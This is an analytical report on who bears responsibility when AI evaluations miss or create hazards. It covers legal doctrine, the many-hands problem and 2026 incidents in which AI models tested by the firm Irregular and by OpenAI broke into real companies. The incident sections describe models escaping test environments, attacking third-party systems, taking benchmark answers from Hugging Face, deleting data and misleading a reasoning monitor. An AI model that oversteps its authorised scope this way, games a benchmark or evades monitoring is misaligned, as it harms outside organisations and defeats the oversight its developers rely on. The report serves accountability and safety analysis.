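# Who answers when AI evaluation misses a hazard: responsibility among benchmark providers, testing firms, auditors and deployers

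## The AI evaluation chain and how responsibility spreads across it

AI assurance is the work of testing, auditing or certifying an AI system so that other people can rely on claims about it. A single organisation rarely does all of this. The developer, which builds the system, may score it on questions from a benchmark provider such as a university group, pay a specialist testing firm to attack it, and ask an outside auditor to check its procedures against a written standard. A deployer, such as a hospital, bank or employer, then puts the system to use. Together, these organisations make up an evaluation chain.

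Sometimes everyone in the evaluation chain misses a danger, and sometimes a test creates one, as in the 2026 incidents around the testing firm Irregular. Responsibility for a missed hazard is largely unsettled for AI, but courts have considered much the same question about accountants since the 1920s, and later about credit rating agencies and product certifiers.

### One product, five accurate statements

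In an invented example, patients of a hospital group type their symptoms into the group's app at night, and an assistant built on a language model replies with medical advice, drawing on the patient's record. Five organisations have each vouched for some part of the assistant.

| Party | What it sees | What it can truthfully state | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its training, but not the hospital's app | The model answers general medical questions well | Whether it suits a given clinic |
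| Benchmark provider | Its own exam-style questions and the scores | The model answered 91% of them correctly | Whether a high score means safe advice |
| Testing firm | The model, through a test account, for two weeks | Its testers could not trick the model into dangerous advice | Whether the finished product is safe |
| Auditor | The developer's documents and staff | The developer follows its written risk procedure | Whether the model's answers are right |
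| Deployer | The app, the patients and the other parties' reports | The app works, and staff in a pilot liked it | Whether the model is sound |

Now suppose the app can send only a limited amount of text and drops the oldest entries when a record is too long. A patient diagnosed with kidney disease twelve years ago asks about back pain. The model never receives the diagnosis and suggests ibuprofen, a common painkiller that can seriously damage weak kidneys. All five statements remain true. The benchmark questions contained every fact needed to answer them. The testers typed their own conversations, with no records attached, and the auditor confirmed a risk procedure that covered only the model. The hospital's engineers checked that records arrived, but used only short ones.

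Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain why checks on separate components can fail to cover the whole system in this way. A statistical guarantee about one component may not hold once it is combined with others, and evaluators may have examined their components against different threats. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the organisation at the end of the chain: suppliers keep what they know confidential, a supplier does not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk arises only when the components interact. Fuller disclosure would solve the confidentiality problem, but it would not have helped the kidney patient, because nobody in the chain had anything to disclose.

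The entries in the table's last column have real counterparts. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, including one who built machine-translation demonstrations and benchmarks. He did not think it was his job to deal with biased translations, and believed that "final responsibility lies at the client's side". To the interviewers, he seemed to be stating a fact rather than excusing himself. Companies have taken similar positions in public. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, collects comments on who should bear the loss. The software company Salesforce said customers were responsible for deciding how to use its general-purpose tools. Anthropic warned that holding developers solely responsible for all harms could hinder progress. The Future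 Society, a non-profit, argued that absolute liability for auditors would assume they are able to audit for novel risks, and preferred that developers, deployers and auditors share liability. Each of these positions is reasonable, which is part of why responsibility is hard to assign.

An audit of the whole product might have caught the dropped entries, but such audits are scarce. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept 58 that dealt seriously with how a system's parts fit together. They cite an earlier count in which over 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and 3% the full system. Some of the 58 documents still equated the model with the full system. One set out to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only metrics for the model. About two thirds of the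 58 described joint audits, with three auditing roles on average, and left implicit who led the work and who was responsible for its outcome. The searches ended in November 2024, so the review misses the newest practice, but it suggests that hiring another auditor may only produce another statement of narrow scope.

### Moral responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" can mean at least three different things. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. Accountability is having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or suffer a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability.

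Blame, legal liability and the duty to explain can easily fall on different parties. A hospital engineer who noticed the missing entries and kept quiet deserves blame, even if no court orders her to pay. Her employer may have to pay damages because she kept quiet, even though its directors knew nothing. The benchmark provider may not have to explain itself to anyone.

That last gap matters because accountability needs two parties. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes an actor that owes explanations to a "forum" that can question, judge and sometimes punish it. They argue that any working arrangement must settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. In an evaluation chain, evaluators usually answer to the paying client. The testing firm explains itself to the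 developer, which has reasons to prefer a short report, and the patient has no say.

### Many hands

Assigning blame among many contributors was difficult before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the usual answers, blaming the person at the top or the whole body collectively, distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each person on a causal criterion, whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome, and a volitional one, whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion that would excuse them.

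Much then depends on which excuses count. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same anyway, because if it clears one contributor, it clears each of the others in turn, until no one is responsible. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, provided that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this test the hospital has a weak excuse, since faults where two systems connect are familiar. The testing firm has a stronger one because it had no access to the app, though one may ask why it accepted a job on those terms.

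Thompson concedes that the blame one can fairly assign to individuals often falls short of the scale of the disaster. His remedy is to appoint independent, knowledgeable overseers whose specific duty is to watch the structure and have it changed. That works best inside an organisation, where somebody has the authority to appoint them, but nobody has such authority over five independent firms. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a modest substitute, an assurance process that includes a matrix of each participant's level of involvement at every stage of a system's life. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried the process on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool. The trials are early evidence that the process is useful, but there is not yet evidence that rival firms would accept the duties the matrix assigns them.

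Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) applied the many-hands problem to software and identified three more barriers to accountability. Programmers treat "bugs" as a natural hazard for which no one is at fault. People blame the computer, which cannot bear blame. Software companies claim ownership of their products but deny liability for them in their licence terms. The 2022 paper by Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, returns to these barriers and argues that machine learning has made the "bug" excuse more plausible. Its example is an imagined skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developer can describe any wrong diagnosis as an expected error. A developer who cited an evaluation score as proof of quality can therefore use the same score to excuse a later accident.

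Since 1996, the work behind a system has spread across separate companies, which keep control of their own components and sell access to them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the limit of what each company can see of the chain its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps whom those firms deal with, and little beyond. The developer does not know how customers will use its model, and the customers cannot inspect how the developer trained it, so often nobody knows enough about both to assess the risk. Cobbe and colleagues add that large providers shape this arrangement to their own advantage, through take-it-or-leave-it terms that keep control and disclaim legal accountability. The chain they describe consists of firms whose systems data passes through. Auditors and benchmark providers are mostly outside that flow and contribute only statements, so they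 can probably see even less of the chain.

Widder and Nafus argue that the engineers' attitude comes from modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that each team can ignore the insides of the others. One interviewee compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipe ends up as a gun barrel. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, by Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, argues instead that AI supply chains lack modularity, along with the conventional practices that let other industries isolate and correct a fault. Both can be right, because engineers divide up the work as though faults would stay inside one part, when in fact they spread to others. It is uncertain how common any of this is. The 27 interviews, with some participants recruited through personal contacts, can't establish how many engineers reason this way, and *Mapping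 the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the empirical record of who supplies whom as underdeveloped.

### What the bystander experiments add

Diffusion of responsibility means that each party's sense of duty, or its legal duty, weakens because others share the task. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) provides the classic evidence for the psychological effect. A New York University student sat alone in a room and joined what seemed to be a discussion over an intercom, but the other voices were recordings. One of them began to stammer, choke and beg for help, as if in an epileptic seizure. The student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing, and the experimenters timed how long she took to leave the room and report the emergency.

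| Other listeners she believed present | Students tested | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time | Chance that at least one listener reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from the paper to its results. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, and they act independently, at least one helps with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For five listeners that is 1 − 0.69<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.84. So the victim was about as likely to get help by the end of the seizure from five people as from one. Help came later with five listeners, though. At 45 seconds, a lone listener had about an even chance of having acted, while with five listeners the chance was zero. Philpot (2020) notes more generally that a lower chance of each individual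 helping does not establish how often a victim gets help from somebody.

When the other listener claimed to be a premedical student with emergency-ward experience, all five students in that condition still reported the seizure. There was no sign that they left the matter to the expert, but five is a very small sample. Students who knew that others were listening said afterwards that it had made no difference to them. If that generalises, we will learn little from asking firms whether they rely on one another's work.

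The bystander effect has held up. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed a large body of research and found that the presence of others makes an individual less likely to help. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* reports that the review covered 105 independent effects. The effect can depend on the kind of help. In *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, which asked people what they would do, it appeared for calling the police and helping the victim, but not for confronting the perpetrator or asking others for help.

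The bystander findings apply only partly to companies. The students faced an obvious emergency, alone, for a few minutes, with no assigned task. A testing firm has a contract, a fee, a reputation and weeks to think, and it usually misses a hazard because it never noticed it. Firms can also read each other's reports, which should help. The closest resemblance is that the experiment deliberately kept the students from seeing what the others were doing, so each could suppose that somebody was already acting. The accountability horizon creates a similar condition without anyone imposing it. The bystander studies therefore offer a plausible mechanism, but no estimate of how strong it is among firms. The case of the translation engineer who expected the next person along to know about bias is more direct evidence, but it is only one case.

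### Why a stranger to the contract struggles to sue the checker

A checker that missed a hazard can be held responsible through contract, negligence or regulation. A contract generally binds only the parties who made it. The hospital can sue the developer, and the developer can sue the testing firm or the auditor, though often only up to a capped amount. The patient has no contract with any of the checkers, and a benchmark provider that posts its questions for free may have no client. Regulation can impose duties on a checker regardless of its contracts, but only where legislation covers it, and fines ordinarily go to the state rather than the victim.

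That leaves negligence, for which the claimant must prove that the checker owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused her loss. Claims by outsiders often fail at the duty stage, for reasons that go back to *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 decision of New York's highest court. The accountants Touche, Niven had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing in a general way that the importer would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about a million dollars, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares lent it money and made a loss. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to let the lender sue for mere negligence, because accountants would then face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He left open a claim for fraud, which could cover accountants who certified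 figures without genuinely believing them. Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, he had allowed a buyer of beans to recover from weighers hired by the seller, where the weighers knew exactly who would pay in reliance on their certificate.

English law reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in an electrical company, Fidelity, and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that reported a profit when, Caparo alleged, the company had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty to Caparo, either as an outside investor or as a shareholder buying more shares. For a duty to exist, the harm had to be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties close enough, and the duty fair, just and reasonable to impose. The audit's purpose decided the case, because Parliament required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the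 directors, and Caparo had used it to choose an investment.

Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that many state courts follow, is somewhat more generous. Someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business is liable for the financial loss of a limited group of people. The supplier must intend the information to guide them, or know that the client intends this, in a particular transaction or one substantially like it. A testing firm could fall within the rule if it knows its report is going to the hospital group to help it decide whether to buy, but probably does not if the report ends up on the developer's website for anyone to read.

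These rules all concern lost money, but the kidney patient was physically harmed. Courts are more willing to find a duty when a careless check leads to bodily injury. Section 324A of the same *Restatement* covers someone who undertakes a service that he should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. It applies if his carelessness increases the danger, if he has taken over a duty owed to that person, or if somebody relied on him. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. But the patient must still show that the checker undertook to examine the thing that hurt her. The testing firm agreed to try to trick the model, but not to examine how the app shortened records.

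A disclaimer narrows the undertaking further. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963) a bank escaped liability for a careless credit reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". But in *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989) the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against an ordinary home buyer. A mortgage lender had hired the surveyor, but he knew the buyer would depend on his valuation.

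Legislation can widen the group of people to whom an auditor is liable. Under section 552, someone with a public duty to supply information is liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect, in the kinds of transaction it is meant to cover. This rule might apply to an AI audit that a statute requires for the public's benefit, but it would not apply to a voluntary one. In 2024, NTIA asked whether auditors should be responsible for faulty audits "also as public fiduciaries", meaning people who owe loyalty to the public as well as to the client. It left the question to courts, agencies and legislatures.

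## One testing firm, several laboratories: the Irregular incidents of 2026

Irregular is a security company with offices in Israel and the United States. Large AI developers hire it to test models before release. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that Irregular had built. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but it had an open internet connection, and nobody appears to have noticed for months.

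In these incidents, the evaluations themselves harmed organisations that had never bought the models, read a report about them or agreed to take part. The hospital patient in the earlier example, by contrast, was harmed by a fault that no evaluation had covered.

### How the incidents came to light

Security trainers call this kind of exercise "capture the flag". Irregular invents a company, builds a network for it and hides secret information, the flag, on one of the machines. The model must break in and retrieve it. Developers switch off the filters that normally stop their models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure what the models can do without them. The boundary of the test network is then the main protection for everyone outside it.

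Anthropic found the open connection because of an unrelated accident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search that followed. Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next. Of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six had ended in an intrusion. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, which happened to have the same name as Irregular's fictional target, and reached a database of real records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them a security company's. An unreleased research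 model broke into a third company's application.

On 27 July Anthropic, the client, told Irregular, the tester, what had happened in Irregular's own environment. Anthropic also contacted the three victims, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and Anthropic published its account the next day. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target, and had found and used credentials for it. For its statement about the extent of the damage, OpenAI relied on an investigation by Irregular, the firm whose environment had failed. Meta announced an incident of its own on 5 August, as Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported.

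Anthropic's first search was incomplete because the AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. The run took place in January 2026, making it the earliest known incident; in July Anthropic had dated the first incidents to April. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass, and found no further case as serious as these four. Anthropic also disclosed in September that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which it had not mentioned in its July account.

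Google was the last developer to disclose an incident. On 18 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular was running the test and that its spokesperson confirmed that the same security issues were behind the other developers' incidents. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that Gemini reportedly took no information. Irregular's spokesperson also said that the firm had notified all the relevant developers in late July. If so, Google knew for about seven weeks before it told the public.

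### Misunderstanding, misconfiguration or human oversight

| Organisation | When it learned | When it went public | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July, and 9 September for the fourth incident | A "misunderstanding" with its partner, which left a misconfiguration that neither side knew about |
| Irregular | 27 July, from Anthropic | August | Unintended internet access, and "human oversight" in choosing a company name |
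| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | A "testing-environment misconfiguration" |
| Meta | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August | A "misconfiguration" during testing |
| Google | Late July, by Irregular's account | 18 September | No cause in its quoted statement, which mentioned changes to its partner's testing |

Who was responsible depends on whether the cause was a "misconfiguration" or a "misunderstanding". If somebody set up a machine wrongly, Irregular is the most likely culprit because it built the environment. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reported that Meta blamed an error by its evaluation partner. If the two sides had different ideas about what the setting should be, both failed to write it down or to ask. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards,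 and that evaluations of this type typically have internet access. If so, the connection may have been an ordinary feature that nobody removed. But OpenAI wrote that its tests were meant to be offline, and Irregular told the *Wall Street Journal* the same about Google's. The contracts might settle what each side had promised, and may also limit what one could recover from the other, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI quotes from them.

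Anthropic went furthest in accepting a share of the responsibility. In its July post it said that many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The "as if" meant that Anthropic was promising to fix its side of the arrangement and explain itself, without conceding that it was solely to blame or that it owed anyone money.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match between the fictional company's name and a real domain to a human oversight. That explains why the models picked that particular victim, but not why they could reach it. The same post mentions that clients usually want results from at least thousands of simulated attacks on several models within 48 to 72 hours. Irregular gives this as background and does not claim that haste caused the error. Still, such a deadline leaves little time to check the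 environment, and if the developers set the deadlines, they share responsibility for that.

Ignorance is a weak excuse for either side. Thompson's test, from the literature on many hands, is whether mistakes of that kind were probable, and an unwanted connection is among the most predictable ways a sealed network can fail. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told Semafor in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that preventing it was a matter of "basic control measures".

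The models' own conduct makes it harder still to divide responsibility. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It reasoned that the models took what they found to be part of the exercise because they had been told they were offline. By September it had tested that explanation. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped on its own in the real incident but kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was in scope. It attacked much less often when the researchers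 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. This moves some of the responsibility back to the developer, because Irregular had no part in training Claude. Irregular had written that the name-collision incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could easily have exploited such a poorly protected site. Both companies can be partly right. Anthropic still believes that proper network isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but a more cautious model would have done less damage on an open network.

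### One scenario or several

In its August post, Irregular wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later public disclosures did not describe "materially separate incidents". But Anthropic had already written that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and its descriptions support this. Only the Opus 4.7 runs involved a company with the fictional target's name. Mythos 5 and the research model were working on other exercises and reached their victims by other routes.

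The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Irregular was thinking of its other customers. OpenAI's model and Google's each encountered a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and Irregular says a few customers had used the badly named exercise. That exercise could therefore explain incidents at several developers, including one at Anthropic, while the open connection also affected at least two more exercises. The summary at the top of Irregular's post doesn't distinguish the naming problem from the open connection, so someone who read only the summary would think that withdrawing one exercise had removed the danger.

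Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He also noted that Irregular had given three explanations for the name collision: an engineer's oversight, a domain too obscure for its checks to find, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the exercise is built. Irregular proposed repeating the name check before each run, which would directly address only the last of these. Woodward's criticism matters in practice because a wrongly chosen name is one engineer's slip, while a connection that stayed open across several exercises suggests that nobody was checking the environment as a whole.

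Irregular has never published a total. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later said it had already notified every relevant developer by then, which would include Google. Confidentiality is a plausible reason for the silence. However, Irregular opened a post a little later by saying it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", when Google had not yet made one. Further down, it wrote "some of the relevant parties" instead. A testing firm that owes its clients discretion can't easily give the public a full count, even when the people at risk are outsiders.

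### The checks that nobody owned

Anthropic and Irregular have both listed precautions that might have prevented the intrusions. The table lists these alongside what each side could have done.

| Check | Irregular's position | The developer's position | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the network closed? | Built the environment | Expected it to be offline, and told the models so | Neither side found the open connection |
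| Does the fictional name belong to anyone? | Chose the name and normally checked it | No reported role | The check missed a little-known domain |
| Can the model reach its intended target? | Built the target | Could have asked for a trial run | In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model turned to real systems after trouble reaching the target |
| Does the prompt set limits? | Designed the scenario | Anthropic used its own prompt | Anthropic's prompts did not state which systems were in scope |
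| Has a run left the test network? | Could have monitored the logs | Could have monitored the logs and transcripts | The intrusions went unnoticed, some of them for months |

Irregular was plainly responsible for naming the company, and Anthropic for the wording of its own prompt. But nobody seems to have been responsible for checking the developer's statement that the model was offline against the state of Irregular's machines. The same kind of gap harmed the hospital patient, but here a single test of the connection would have exposed it.

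No party took full responsibility for monitoring, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its spring programme to strengthen security had overlooked evaluations, especially external ones. Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because a model in a hacking exercise is supposed to look like an attacker, so existing tools flag legitimate actions. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied, in The Record's article, that this was essentially the service Irregular sells.

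Later tests partly support both. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If a developer ordered 5,000 runs before a release, and each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending in an intrusion, the chance of at least one intrusion would still be 1 − 0.9999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 39%. A reviewer who read only a small sample of the transcripts would probably miss it.

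Another tester's experience suggests that faster detection was possible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and some of them took unauthorised actions on real services. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute knew its models were online, so it had more reason to watch the traffic than Irregular and its clients, who thought their connection was closed.

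### New rules for testers and an outside investigation

Irregular disabled the affected exercise, and by 7 August it had cut off internet access for every model it tests, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. It also promised more manual review, an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and an open white paper on how to run such tests safely. It gave no date for the paper. Woodward complained that the plan lacked deadlines, a named person responsible for each fix, and a way for outsiders to check the results. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions.

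Anthropic's practices of 31 August are more specific. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model itself.
- Before a run, the tester has the model try to escape under close human supervision, and confirms that the exercise has a solution.
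- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope. It gives boundaries as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", because a mere statement that the model is offline may be false.
- A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends it.

These practices address every check in the table except the company name, and Anthropic says it follows them internally as well. Anthropic asks for the network settings to be verified before every evaluation, but does not specify in its published text whether the tester or Anthropic should do it. If each assumes the other has looked, the original mistake could recur. The practices are also a private arrangement between Anthropic and its partners, with no provision for compensating outsiders.

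Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent account of all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period in which the incidents occurred and permits employees to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate work that assessed an August company document using only that document. METR has also looked for similar accidents in its own evaluations and, in an initial scan, found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party (METR, 2026).

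Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional investigation into AI hacking, but the FBI had not announced one by 24 September, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, which would leave out everyone involved in these incidents. Some legal experts thought a prosecution would face a very high burden, since the models acted autonomously and nobody had designed them to break into other networks. As of August, neither Irregular nor its clients had said whether they had notified any regulator.

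Civil liability drew more political interest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that AI developers should not be exempt from it. Uren (2026) agreed in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, describing the recent hacks as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented.

### Can anyone blame the AI?

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed the section in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316. It took effect at the start of 2026, so it was in force when the earliest known run took place.

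If one of the companies that Claude entered sued in California, Anthropic could not use the defence, because it developed the model. Irregular's position is less clear. It built an environment for the AI to act in, which is not the same as developing an AI, and the developers seem to have reduced the safeguards, so "modified" fits poorly too. The outcome would depend on whether Irregular "used" the AI. OpenAI describes Irregular as running the evaluations, and a firm that is paid to set a model to work on a task uses it in any ordinary sense. Anthropic, however, describes its own incidents as evaluations that it regularly runs before release, with its own prompt, in an environment that its partner built. If Anthropic operated the model and Irregular supplied only the environment, Irregular could argue that it was not a user. No court appears to have ruled on the phrase yet.

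The answer might matter less than it seems. Section 1714.46 removes one defence but creates no new claim, so the plaintiff would still have to prove negligence. Defendants may still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so Irregular and the developer could each blame the other. A claim against Irregular would probably focus on the open connection, where the defence that the AI acted alone would be weak anyway.

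The *Ultramares* limit on claims by outsiders who relied on a careless statement would also do little to protect Irregular, because the victims had not relied on any statement. They would argue that Irregular and its clients carried on a risky activity and failed to contain it, which looks more like an ordinary accident case. They would have difficulty because courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial damage, and it is unsettled how far copied credentials or deleted records count as anything more. Computer-crime statutes avoid that problem but generally require knowing access, and according to all the published accounts, nobody knew that the connection was open.

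### The Hugging Face breach and the LASST suit

The most closely related lawsuit concerns the earlier OpenAI accident, in which Irregular played no part. OpenAI (2026) recounts that it was internally testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a benchmark named ExploitGym. Both models had reduced safeguards. They had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software at the edge of the test environment and used it to escape. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and broke into its production systems to take them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its side. OpenAI later found that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. It asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour.

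Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. Lotz (2026) summarises the complaint in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It is suing under California's data access and fraud statutes and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and seeks an injunction against unauthorised access and unfair business practices.

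LASST was not the target of the hack, so it has to show a loss of its own. It says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. That theory has some support, because the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that staff time an organisation diverts to counter a threat to its mission can count as such a loss under the Unfair Competition Law. LASST will probably find it harder to prove that OpenAI "knowingly" caused the access. It points to the company's decisions to disable the models' safeguards and to set them tasks they could not solve as intended.

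Even a complete victory would leave the Irregular incidents largely unresolved. OpenAI built the models, ran the test and maintained the environment, so the court will not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a hired tester. An injunction also would not compensate anyone. By the end of September, the press had reported no suit by a victim of the Irregular tests, and neither Irregular nor its clients had answered Martin's question about whether any was considering one. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in September that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

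## Credit rating agencies and the defence that a rating is an opinion

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt and publishes its judgment as a grade, the highest being AAA. Investors who have no contract with the agency rely on the grade when deciding what to buy. For decades the agencies seldom paid damages for a bad rating, mainly because they argued that a rating was only an opinion. After the financial crisis of 2008, an Australian court rejected that defence. In the United States, the agencies settled the largest cases, and a reform meant to make them liable stalled the day it took effect.

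### Who paid for the ratings and who had to use them

In a typical deal of the mid-2000s, a bank pooled several thousand home loans and sold bonds repaid from the borrowers' payments. It divided the bonds into layers, with the bottom layer absorbing the first losses and the top layer the last, so the top could be much safer than the average loan in the pool. A rating agency modelled how many borrowers might default and decided how large the top layer could be and still be rated AAA. In subprime deals, which pooled loans to people with weak credit, the AAA layer usually made up 80–95% of the total.

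The bank that issued the bonds chose the agency and paid it. Bonds rated AAA were easier to sell and cost the bank less in interest, so it had reason to prefer whichever agency would give that rating to the largest share of the bonds. The three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products, according to an investigation by a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

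Many investors could not ignore credit ratings, because US regulators officially recognised certain agencies and wrote their ratings into financial rules, such as those on how much capital a bank must hold against an investment. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, found that investors often relied on ratings blindly, but that some were obliged to use them. An agency could therefore lose some of the market's trust and still keep much of its business.

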